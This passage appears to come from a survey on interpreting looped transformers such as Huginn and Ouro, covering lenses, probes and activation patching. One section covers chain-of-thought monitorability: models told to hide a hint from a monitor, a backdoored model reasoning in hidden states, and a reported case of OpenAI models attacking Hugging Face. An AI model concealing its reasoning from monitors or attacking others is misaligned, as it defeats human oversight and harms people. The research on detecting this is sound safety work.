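A looped transformer classifies the text so far each time it chooses a token, so every token has its own trace. The classes are the entries in the model's vocabulary, which can number 65,536 or more. Researchers usually follow the *rank* of one token, which is its position when all the entries are sorted from highest score to lowest. If the scores come from the network's own output stage, the token at rank 1 is the stop-now answer.

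### Huginn and Ouro

Two openly released models have been the main test subjects. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Two opening layers, the prelude P, turn the text x into a set of vectors e. A core R of four layers then updates a state that starts as random noise, and two closing layers, the coda C, turn the last state into next-token probabilities:

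e = P(x)

h(0) = random noise

h(t) = R(e, h(t−1))

p = C(h(T))

The core receives the text again at every step, as in Bansal and colleagues' networks with recall. The user chooses the number of steps, T. In training, the researchers drew T at random, with an average of 32. At 32 steps, the model's eight layers give a depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. The loss applies only to the output after the last step, but because T varies during training, the coda learns to decode states from many points in a run.

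Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, designed Ouro differently. The larger of its two versions has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192. The text enters only at the start. The output layer makes a prediction after every step, and the loss uses all four predictions:

L = g(1) L(1) + … + g(4) L(4) − β H(g)

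L(t) is the next-token loss after step t. A small gate in the model sets g(t), the probability of stopping at step t. H(g) is the entropy of the four stopping probabilities, and β sets how much that entropy counts. This is per-step training with weights that the model learns. Without the entropy term, the last step would end up with nearly all the weight. Later steps tend to have lower losses, so they gain weight, receive more training and improve further.

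The table gives the percentage of questions that the larger Ouro model answered correctly. MMLU is a set of exam questions on many subjects. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and the model wrote out its reasoning for those questions.

| Steps per token | MMLU, base version | AIME 2025, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 67.6 | 40.7 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 50.7 |
| 4 (as in training) | 74.6 | 50.3 |
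| 6 | 73.8 | 46.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 24.3 |

Accuracy falls on both tests when the model runs for more steps than it did in training, but it falls much more on the competition. An exam question only requires the model to pick one option, while a competition solution can be thousands of tokens long, so a slightly higher error rate per token could make many more competition answers wrong.

### Two readings of the same state

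*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) argues that looped models can simulate written reasoning internally, producing "latent thoughts" at each pass. If Huginn does this, its trace for a calculation should contain the intermediate results. To look for them, Lu, Yang and colleagues (*Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, 2025) ran Huginn for 16 steps on short calculations such as (9 + 8) × 2, with instructions and examples that made it answer immediately.

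They read each state in two ways. The logit lens applies the final rescaling, norm, and the output matrix W_U directly. The coda lens first passes the state through the two closing layers, as the network itself does after its last step:

CodaLens(h) = norm(C(norm(h))) W_U

The table shows the five highest-ranked tokens in one example.

| State at step 16 | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After the first core layer | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
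| After the fourth core layer | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Only the logit lens produces digits after the first layer, and only the coda lens does after the fourth, where the logit lens produces nonsense. Lu and colleagues averaged the rank of the model's eventual answer over 100 questions and found the same pattern at every step. With the logit lens, the answer ranked high after most core layers but dropped sharply after the fourth. With the coda lens, it ranked high only after the fourth. On a graph of all the layers, the model seems to reach the answer and lose it again 16 times.

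Training explains the coda lens's behaviour. In normal use, the coda receives only states from the fourth core layer, so it has not been trained to read states from the other three. Its readings after the fourth layer are the answers Huginn would give if it stopped at that step, and its readings after the other layers are artefacts. The logit lens is harder to explain. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output may need an unusual form because it goes both to the coda and to the next step. But Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found nearly the opposite when they applied the logit lens to Huginn's replies to eight chat prompts. The probability it gave to the actual next token was low throughout the core, at 0.02 to 0.045, and peaked after the fourth layer. The two studies used different prompts and measures, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

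### Intermediate results in 67 sums

To look for hidden reasoning, Lu and colleagues used, for each lens, only the layer it read best. Huginn got just 19% of the 2,000 calculations right. From those correct answers, the researchers took 67 in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for instance, the intermediate result is 6 and the final one is 7. If the model worked as a person does on paper, 6 should rise in the ranking before 7.

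Instead, both digits rose quickly in rank over the first few steps, and the final result generally ranked higher. In most examples, though, the two switched places around step 6. The researchers mention that the model might be re-evaluating its answer there, but leave this for later work.

The test could have missed hidden reasoning. The output stage ranks tokens by how likely they are to come next. For 2 × 3 + 1, the model should never output the intermediate result 6, so training does not push 6 up the ranking even if the model has computed it. Lu and colleagues also used the word "the" as their baseline, but an unrelated digit would have been better. All the examples in the prompt had one-digit answers, so every digit should rise whether or not the model has computed it.

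Without written reasoning, Huginn solved 3.1% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K with 4 steps per token, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written reasoning and 64 steps, it solved 24.9%, or 38.1% under looser rules about the format of the answer. Writing gives the model more computation, since it runs all its steps again for each token. That alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because going from 32 steps to 256 without writing brought no gain. A written result also becomes part of the text that every later step receives.

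Lu and colleagues found little evidence of structured hidden reasoning, but they say they have not ruled it out. It might be too subtle, or spread too widely through the states, for their tools to detect.

### Aiming the Jacobian lens

Wang and Reid used a more sensitive tool, the Jacobian lens that Gurnee and colleagues had developed for ordinary transformers. To apply it to a looped model, they number every use of a layer in order, so Ouro has 192 positions and Huginn, at 16 steps, has 68. They can then aim the lens from a state at position v at any later position u, not only at the last layer:

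J(v→u) = E[∂h(u) / ∂h(v)]

The lens averages the effect of a change at v over 1,000 passages of text, and the output layer then reads J(v→u) h(v).

The average is useful only if the effect is similar from passage to passage. Suppose a change in the state at v raises the score for "Italy" by 1 in half of the passages and lowers it by 1 in the rest. The average is zero, so the lens will not detect "Italy" in that part of the state, even though the change affects the score in every passage. The further apart v and u are, the more the effects differ and the weaker the average becomes.

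Wang and Reid first aimed the lens at the final state, as researchers do with ordinary transformers. On Ouro, this lens showed only punctuation for the first three steps. They then fitted a separate lens for each step, aimed at the end of that step, and these showed meaningful words from step 2 onwards. The punctuation appeared because the first lens was aimed too far ahead.

Ouro's output layer can decode the state at the end of each step directly, without a special lens, because the loss trained it to do so. After step 3, the top token matches the final output for 92% of tokens, so only about 8% have their decision time at step 4. How well the output layer can decode a state depends more on training than on how close the state is to the end. One layer before the end of the whole run, agreement with the final output is only 71%, even though that state comes 47 layers after the end of step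 3.

The model's own gate gives similar timing without any lens. It assigns average stopping probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 to the four steps. These figures come from ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict, so hard questions may take longer.

### Huginn's sliding window

On Huginn, a lens works only within about two steps of its target. Wang and Reid used four lenses to read one run on the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is".

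| Target of the lens | Steps at which Tokyo ranks first |
|---|---|
| End of step 4 | 2 and 3 |
| End of step 8 | 7 |
| End of step 12 | 10 and 11 |
| Final output | 14 and 15 |

The answer can be read with the first lens by step 2, and the other lenses show that it is still present later. Someone who used only the last lens would conclude that the model reaches the answer near the end of the run.

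The choice of lenses can also create a false trend. Wang and Reid asked a model what the largest land animal eats and counted how often related words, such as "tree" and "food", appeared in the readings. With four lenses, the count rose through the run, suggesting a gradual build-up of related ideas. But later states were closer to the target of the lens that read them, and most of the rise disappeared when the researchers used a lens for every step. The count was then 5 in the first window, between 31 and 44 through most of the run, and 92 in the coda.

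Researchers could fit one lens and reuse it across steps instead of fitting a new one for each, because the core does much the same thing each time. The lenses aimed at steps 8 and 12 were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991.

### Swapping the input

Tokyo remains readable from step 2 to the end of the run. The model might have stored it in the state or might be recomputing it from the prompt at every step, and the trace would look the same in both cases.

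Wang and Reid left the state alone but, from a chosen step onwards, fed the core a different prompt of the same length. They used three pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair differing by one word, and swapped them in both directions and at several points in the run. In all 30 configurations, the model gave the answer to the new prompt, even when the swap came at step 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two steps, and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four.

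If Huginn stored its answer, that answer should have survived at least some of the late swaps. Wang and Reid conclude that Huginn continually recomputes its answer and has a memory of only about two steps. Three pairs of prompts is a small sample, but the result agrees with what Bansal and colleagues found on mazes when they replaced the state and kept the input. The speed of the recovery also fits Lu and colleagues' finding that accuracy hardly improved after the first eight steps.

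Wang and Reid also weakened the prompt instead of replacing it. With the prompt at 75% of its normal strength, the model still gave its usual next token for at least seven of eight prompts. At 25% or less, it never did, even when they weakened the prompt only during the last four steps. This test is harder to interpret than the swap, because a weakened prompt is unlike anything in training and could disrupt the model for other reasons.

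### The currency of the boot-shaped country

Wang and Reid followed the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" through Ouro. To answer, the model has to identify Italy, which the prompt does not name. In the middle layers of step 1, the lens shows only "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In the same layers of step 2, it shows "Italy", which is still there in steps 3 and 4.

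Other prompts took more or fewer steps. For a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was already the top token at the end of step 1. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared at the end of step 2, but the full answer did not settle in the middle layers until step 4.

Separate lenses detect Italy in the middle of step 2 and in the middle of step 3, but a lens aimed from the first point to the second does not. This suggests that the representation of Italy does not simply stay in place between steps. Wang and Reid infer that each step converts its conclusions into a form close to output words, and that the next step encodes them again. Per-step training would encourage this.

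A second version of the riddle asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered "the Italian lira". Across the four steps, the number of places where the lens found "Italy" rose from 177 to 390. The count for "euro", a plausible wrong answer, peaked at 259 in step 2 and then fell to 188. A different way of counting gave the same trends. Huginn answered "the Euro", and the lens found words for Italy in only five places in the whole run. Unless the lens missed other occurrences, Huginn failed because it never identified the country.

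These readings are more informative than the answers Ouro would give if stopped at each step, which show only what the model would output next. However, the researchers knew to look for Italy because they knew the riddle's solution. Someone monitoring a model for unexpected plans would not know which word to look for.

### Reading states instead of written reasoning

A written chain of thought is easy to read, and the model uses it as input for later tokens, but it can omit or misstate what drove the answer. The states contain everything that the model carries from one step to the next, but a reader sees only what a particular lens can turn into words. Wang and Reid tried to reconstruct states from up to 50 vocabulary directions of the Jacobian lens. This accounted for 21.5% of the variance in Ouro's states, 10.2% in Huginn's and 4.3% in those of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer. The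 remaining variance may not affect the model's behaviour, but anyone monitoring the model cannot assume this.

Wang and Reid also warn that, because the lens measures how a state influences its target, it cannot detect information that the model holds but isn't currently using to produce the next token. This could include a plan for later in the conversation.

There is some direct evidence on whether looping makes written reasoning less useful to a monitor. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, gave reasoning versions of Ouro questions along with a hint, such as the correct answer presented as the user's guess. A second model then judged whether the written reasoning revealed that the hint had led to the answer. Some correct answers would have occurred without the hint, so the score allows for them:

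R = [P(correct with hint) − P(correct without hint)] / P(correct with hint)

score = min(share of correct answers flagged / R, 1)

For example, if the model is right 80% of the time with the hint and 40% without it, R is 0.5, because at least half of the correct answers depend on the hint. If the monitor flags 30% of the correct answers, the score is 0.6.

When instructed to conceal the hint, the smaller Ouro scored lower on three of the eight tasks with eight steps than with four.

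| Task | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no such clear decline. Changes in accuracy or reasoning length did not fully explain the drops. Eight steps is twice the number Ouro was trained with, though, so a model trained with eight might behave differently. In a separate comparison with ordinary models of similar size or depth, looped models were not systematically harder to monitor. That comparison is less controlled, because the models also differ in their training data and methods.

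Zhu and colleagues are more optimistic about looping. Because training fits Ouro's output layer to the state after every step, they regard the text it produces at each step as a faithful snapshot of what the model represents. They suggest screening these early predictions for harmful content before the user sees anything. They also argue that Ouro's states reflect its decisions better than written reasoning does. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary reasoning model, judged whether two questions meant the same thing, a linear probe could predict its eventual answer almost perfectly. They take this to mean that its written reasoning hardly affected the answer. Ouro's answers, by contrast, changed between steps, with steps 2 and 4 agreeing on only 361 of 1,000 pairs of questions.

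The disagreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time, so 36% agreement suggests an overall shift from one answer toward the other. If the answer was "yes" for 80% of the pairs at step 2 and 20% at step 4, the two steps would agree on 32% even if neither step's answers depended on the questions. Zhu and colleagues' definition of faithfulness requires that changing an intermediate state changes the answer. They considered this impossible to test on Ouro and used the disagreement between steps as a substitute.

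Work on other kinds of hidden reasoning gives some further grounds for optimism. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites a study of a deliberately backdoored model that uses a few internal states in place of written reasoning. Probes detected the model's misaligned reasoning even when its output looked harmless. Another study used a method based on the logit lens to partly recover the intermediate calculations of such models. These models don't repeat their layers as Ouro and Huginn do, so the same methods may work less well on looped models.

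### Looped models in use

The most prominent deployed model that may reason in this way is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) says that OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of the model, as *The Information* had first reported. OpenAI researchers objected to the alarm this caused and said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which amounts to confirming some looping. But Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treated the architecture as a rumour, and Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang called it speculation.

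Astra still writes out some of its reasoning, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought it did less of its reasoning in visible text. This doesn't prove that looping is responsible, because more capable models may need to write less anyway.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that written reasoning had been one of the few ways to work out how several OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that competitors would take the technique further until no readable reasoning remained.

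OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that monitoring might become harder, but for reasons unrelated to such changes in architecture. In November, Pachocki and 14 co-authors reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that architecture does play a part. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a written chain, as did better text prediction in the base model. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

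Architectures can be compared before training by how much computation a model can do in sequence without passing through readable text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of this measure. Counted in layers, it is roughly 48 for an ordinary 48-layer transformer, 192 for Ouro and 132 for Huginn at 32 steps, because each written token ends the hidden sequence. If a 48-layer model could pass its full internal state from token to token, the sequence could reach 480,000 layers over 10,000 tokens. The measure counts ordinary written reasoning as readable even if later training makes it obscure, so a low value doesn't guarantee that a monitor can trust the text.

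Sheffield and colleagues quote Pachocki as saying that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A model that ran its whole stack of layers four times, as Ouro does, could stay within that limit only if the stack were at most half as deep as GPT-4. A model that looped only a small part of its network could stay within the limit more easily.

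## Whether the network uses what the trace shows

A lens can find the word "Italy" partway through a looped model's run, and a probe can recover the class from an early state of an image classifier. In both cases the state contains the information, but later steps may not use it. Interventions can test whether they do. The results are easiest to interpret on tasks with known intermediate steps, because a given change should then produce a specific wrong answer.

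### Copying a state from another run

The most common intervention is *activation patching*. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, A and B, and saves the states from B. The researcher then runs A again, replaces its state at step t with B's state from the same step, and lets the remaining steps finish:

h_A(t) ← h_B(t)

If the network now gives B's answer, the copied state contains something that determines the answer, but the test does not identify what. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which uses such swaps on looped transformers, warns that a whole state may carry several properties at once. If the network still gives A's answer, it did not need the original state at that step, perhaps because it could get the same information elsewhere. Bansal and colleagues' maze networks recovered from such a replacement because they received the maze again at every step.

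A narrower version copies only the part of the state that a probe reads. If P projects a state onto the probe's directions, the patch is

h_A ← h_A + P(h_B − h_A)

If the answer changes, this suggests that the network uses those directions. But a large enough change in any direction might alter the answer, so researchers repeat the patch with the same number of random directions.

### Removing a direction

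Instead of copying information in, one can try to delete it. For a probe direction w of length 1, the intervention is

h′ = h − (h · w) w

Removing a probe's direction from the state and measuring accuracy does not establish whether the network needs the information, although researchers often take a drop as evidence that it does and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows this with a two-number state that holds two copies of a value, (y, y). The probe reads the first copy, so removing its direction leaves (0, y). If the network also reads the first copy, it fails, although y is still in the state. If it reads the second copy, its accuracy doesn't change, although it depends on y completely.

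Jiang found the same problem in trained networks, several of them recurrent. When Jiang removed one direction, a newly fitted probe was almost always as accurate as the old one. The remedy is to keep fitting probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beats chance, then remove the whole set while the network runs. On two tasks, tracking whether a count is odd or even and combining permutations, removing one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while removing equally large random sets eliminated at most 4%.

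Even this drop shows only that the network depends on those directions. In an LSTM on the odd-or-even task, removing 100 directions eliminated nearly all the accuracy above chance, yet a new probe could still read the count's parity 86% of the time. When removal does not lower the network's accuracy, the result is informative only if the new probe fails. In one of Jiang's networks, removing 23 directions reduced the new probe's accuracy to 51% on a two-way question, but the network answered as well as before, so it did not need any linearly decodable parity in that layer.

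The effect must also be measured in the network's output, because removing what a probe reads changes the probe's score whether or not the network uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares features that align only with a probe to features that also rank high by gradient, an estimate of their influence on the output. Removing the first group shifted the probe's reading more (0.24 compared with 0.05), but removing the second group changed far more true-or-false answers.

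### Following a cycle hop by hop

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained looped transformers to follow arrows around a cycle of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the arrows in random order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops. If the path from 3 is 3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9, the answer for four hops is 9. Training applied the loss only to the output after the last iteration, so the network was never directly trained to represent the intermediate nodes 11, 6 and 2.

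The researchers fitted probes for each node along the way and counted a node as decodable when the probe's accuracy was at least 50 points above that of a shuffled-label control. The table shows the results for eight hops. All three designs apply 32 layers in total.

| Layers per iteration | Iterations | When the nodes become decodable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one per iteration in two of three networks, ending by iteration 12 |
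| 4 | 8 | About one per iteration in all three networks, ending by iteration 8 |
| 8 | 4 | Several per iteration in both networks, ending in iteration 4 |

Most networks therefore took about one hop per iteration when they had enough iterations, and several per iteration when they did not. The network in the first row was an exception. Hops 2 to 7 never became decodable, but it still answered 99% of the questions correctly. It may have encoded those nodes in a form that a linear probe does not detect, or used another method.

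A network can learn the task without showing a gradual trace. An ordinary 32-layer transformer with separate weights for each layer also learned it at a lower learning rate, but on four-hop questions almost all its intermediate nodes could be decoded only from layer 25 on.

The network's own output layer was a less reliable guide than the probes. In one of the networks with eight iterations, the stop-now answer moved along the walk as the iterations progressed. It was the node of hop 4 after iteration 4, with probability 0.53, and the node of hop 7 after iteration 7, with probability 1.00. This happened in only one network of each design. In the others, the output layer showed only the final answer.

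To test whether the states affect the answer, Sesodia and colleagues replaced those at the positions where the network writes its answer with states from a run on the same cycle with a different starting node. On six-hop questions, two of three networks gave the other run's answer every time if the swap came after iteration 2 or later. The third did so every time only if the swap came after iteration 6 or later, by which point a network taking one hop per iteration would have finished.

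These swaps show that the answer depends on the copied states, but those states could contain more than the current node. A stricter test copied the state from a run on a different cycle. If the state encodes only that the network is at node 6, the network should continue from node 6 along the arrows of its own cycle and end at a predictable node. It did so more often than chance in only one of five networks with eight iterations, and in that network at most 19% of the time. The copied state may include something tied to the other cycle's arrows, so the experiment leaves open whether the decoded node is the part of the state that the answer depends on.

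### Patching one link in a chain of facts

*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) tested the decoded content more directly, using a looped transformer that had memorised facts linking invented entities. Each question names a starting entity and a series of relations, like "the employer of the sister of Ann's teacher", and the model has to recall each link from its weights. Probes recovered the intermediate entities in the right order.

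The researchers tested the model on chains of ten relations, which it works through in six loops. At a single token, they replaced only the part of the state along the directions that the probe uses to identify the current entity. They copied the replacement from a run that had reached a different entity but had the same relations still to follow. The model then gave the answer implied by the new entity in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the loop.

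From the second loop on, patches along random directions were 67 to 82 percentage points less effective. In the first loop, random patches already produced the new answer 51% of the time, so the result there is weaker evidence about the entity directions. In another control, the copied part came from a run that had reached the same entity by a different route, and the network kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. The patch therefore carried over the entity and almost nothing about the route. Among the looped models discussed here, this is the clearest evidence that a network uses an intermediate result that a probe can decode, though it comes from one trained model.

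The patches also show how far along a chain the network can get in one loop. After one further loop, probes identified each of the next two entities on the new chain in 81% to 98% of cases and the third in 31% to 71%.

Massoli and colleagues also found that training can determine how gradual a trace looks. When they trained models to recall single facts and applied the loss only after the last loop, the facts became readable over several loops, and this happened later in models that had memorised more facts. When they applied a loss at every loop and adjusted a separate readout for each, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop in all eight configurations. The slow rise in the first set of models therefore did not mean that recalling a fact required several loops.

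### One update, different speeds

Sharing weights means that the same rule applies at every step, but what the rule does depends on the state it receives. Suppose a state holds a position n on a ring of ten nodes and a stride k, and the update is

(n, k) → (n + k, k)

with 0 following 9. From (3, 1), the network visits 4, 5 and 6. From (3, 2), it visits 5, 7 and 9.

A step can also cover several hops because it contains several layers, each of which can do a lookup. Some procedures cover more hops with each successive step. If every node's state records where k hops lead, looking up the record at that destination shows where 2k hops lead. Starting from the single arrows, three such steps cover eight hops.

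In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), Wu, Hu and Zhang trained transformers that repeat a block of two layers to follow eight arrows on a graph, with a loss only on the final answer. They applied the output layer after every loop. Within one trained model with eight loops, the readout moved mainly one node per loop on some inputs and mainly two on others. Once it reached the answer, it stayed there when they ran extra loops. In models with only six loops, the readout moved at irregular speeds.

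These readouts come from a small set of example walks, and training had fitted the output layer only to the last state. To test what a loop can do, Wu and colleagues froze a six-loop model and trained linear maps to change the model's state just before one extra loop. Each map treats every token separately, so it cannot follow an arrow by itself. On graphs the model had not seen, one map made the loop advance one node in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without it. Another map made the same loop advance two nodes in 98.2% of cases.

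The researchers traced much of this effect to attention, which determines what information each token receives from the others. They ran the model with each map and swapped only the second layer's attention weights between the two runs, leaving the tokens' content unchanged. Putting the two-node weights into the one-node run raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the share of one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. These are averages over three models, which the researchers chose because their readouts showed both speeds.

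A trained map shows what a loop can be made to do, which may differ from what it does in ordinary runs. But the map seems to rely on abilities the model learned in training. The researchers trained five pairs of models from identical starting weights. One model in each pair had a loss only at the end, and the other had a loss on the correct node at every loop. They then fitted the same kinds of map to both.

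| Loss during training | Map for one node succeeds | Map for two nodes succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Last loop only | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Every loop | 100% | 13.2% |

If the maps did the computation themselves, the model's training should matter much less. The results also show that per-step training makes the trace easier to read partly by making the network compute one hop at a time. The trace therefore no longer shows how the network would have solved the task without per-step training.

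### Skipped steps in modular arithmetic

Some language models produce a fixed number of hidden states in place of written reasoning. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied one such method, CODI, which trains a model to match the internal state of a teacher that does write out its steps. Their small transformer produces six hidden states before it answers. The task is to compute

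s₁ = x₁, then s_t = s_(t−1) x_t + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the values are 3, 13 and 16.

On questions with two multiplications like this one, the logit lens showed the middle value in all six hidden states. The last input was absent from them and reached the answer by a separate route. To test whether the model used the middle value, the researchers swapped one hidden state at a time between questions with the same last input but different middle values. In a second test, they let the answer position read only one of the hidden states and their boundary markers.

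| Hidden state | Answer switches to the other question's when this state is swapped | Accuracy when the answer can read only this state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| 6 | 0% | 28% |

Swapping the last two states had almost no effect, even though the middle value was still readable there. The right-hand column shows that the fifth state can support many correct answers when the model has nothing else to read, since accuracy was only 3.8% with every source blocked. In a normal run, the fifth state is redundant because the earlier states supply the same value.

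With three multiplications, both intermediate values appeared in most of the trained models, but with four to 31, only the last one or two appeared. Liang and Pan explain why a model could succeed with so few. Multiplying by 25 and adding 1 gives 1 (mod 50) if the previous value was even and 26 if it was odd, so everything else about that value is lost. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information in this way. On average, a long question has only about 0.7 multiplications after the last one that loses information, so a rough summary of the early inputs plus the last few multiplications is often enough to find the answer.

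A prime modulus removes this shortcut, because no multiplier from 1 to 40 loses information modulo 41. When the researchers used prime moduli, accuracy fell sharply and they could no longer decode even the last intermediate value. Patching also showed that the hidden states carried more usable information about late inputs than about early ones. This fits the shortcut, whereas poor accuracy alone could mean that the task was harder to learn. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary lookup tables and varied how many of them lost information.

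### Readable features in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) applied probes and interventions to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), the puzzle solver that updates two states, z_L and z_H, and reads its answer from z_H. In Sudoku, probes on the final z_H detected with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke the rule for its row, column or box. In mazes, they detected with 95.7% accuracy whether the model's path validly joined start and goal. These accuracies depend on how common each answer is. If 85% of cells broke no rule, a probe that always answered "no violation" would score 85%.

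Removing the probes' directions barely changed the model's accuracy, and had no more effect than removing random directions. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that these directions have no special causal role. Jiang found that removing a probe's direction usually leaves the information decodable from other directions, so the model could still use information about broken rules.

They also trained sparse autoencoders, which express a state as a sum of a few *features* from a large learned dictionary. They removed either the 50 most active features or 50 random ones, rebuilt the state from the rest and let the model continue. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from example grids.

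| Task and measure | 50 most active features | 50 random features |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Mazes, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 |
| Sudoku, HRM retrained with gradients through all updates within a step | −29.64 | −29.63 |

The researchers infer that the computation is spread widely across the state. But an autoencoder never rebuilds a state perfectly, and the comparison is with a run that used the unaltered state. Most of each change could therefore come from errors in the rebuilding rather than from removing features, which would also explain why the two columns are almost identical. Rebuilding the state without removing any features would measure how much change those errors cause.

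Interventions on whole states had larger effects. In mazes, replacing z_L with the state from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from step 4 onwards, while replacing z_H had little effect until the last step. Yet probes could predict whether the path was valid from either state, with 92.1% accuracy for z_L and 95.7% for z_H. Probe accuracy alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that z_H was the main carrier of the unfinished path. In Sudoku, z_H mattered more, and setting it to zero at a single step did increasing damage later in the run.

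Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, decoded the outputs of the HRM and the related Tiny Recursion Model after their first step and found that they already contained much of the final solution. They called these decodings "observational" and used them only to decide which steps to study. To support causal claims, they added noise to one cell's state and measured where other states changed. In the Tiny Recursion Model's high-level state, 58% of the change in a maze stayed within one cell along the path, compared with 2.6% expected by chance.

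This method also requires checking the strength of the noise. If the noise barely affects the prediction for its own cell, a thin spread of changes across the maze doesn't mean the cell has a wide influence. Miyanishi and Morimura therefore aimed for noise that lowered the cell's own prediction by about 30%. Their measure tracks changes in the states, so it shows how far an influence travels but not whether the final answer depends on it.

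### States the network would never reach

An intervention may put the network into a state that no input would produce, and the network's behaviour in that state may reveal little about normal runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the states that inputs produce fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. The researchers found that three common intervention methods also move states in real networks away from those that inputs produce.

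An intervention that moves the network's state away from its natural states is harmless if the change doesn't affect the rest of the network. For example, if the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 makes no difference. The change is harmful if it activates a normally inactive pathway, because the network can then give the expected answer by a mechanism it never uses in normal runs. Grant and colleagues reduce this risk by training interventions to stay close to natural states, but this does not identify which remaining deviations are harmful.

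Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test for this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on the normal test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions had relied on them. Distance from the natural states poorly predicted this reliance. On a pronoun task, its area under the curve was between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing.

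Liu and Chen's method restricts the units in later layers to the ranges they have in normal runs and checks how much of the answer's lead remains. It worked well when a planted pathway pushed individual units out of range, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 1.00. When every unit stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural, the figure fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

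In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, where an optimiser searched for an effective direction after the researchers had excluded the main ones. Optimisers also readily found the planted pathways. The danger therefore seems greatest when an intervention is trained to produce the desired answer.

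This objection applies most strongly to Wu and colleagues' trained maps, though their success on new graphs and the attention swaps make an accidental pathway less likely. Sesodia and colleagues and Liang and Pan copied whole states from real runs, so each copied state was natural, even if its combination with the surrounding states was not. Massoli and colleagues mixed parts of two states, as in the disc example. Setting a state to zero is riskier still. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that zeros and noise can take a model away from its natural activations. The maze swaps in the HRM are therefore better evidence than the Sudoku runs with z_H set to zero.

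None of the models Liu and Chen tested has a loop. In a recurrent network, an unnatural state passes through the same update repeatedly, and the deviation can grow unless the update is a contraction. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia may therefore not hold for looped models.
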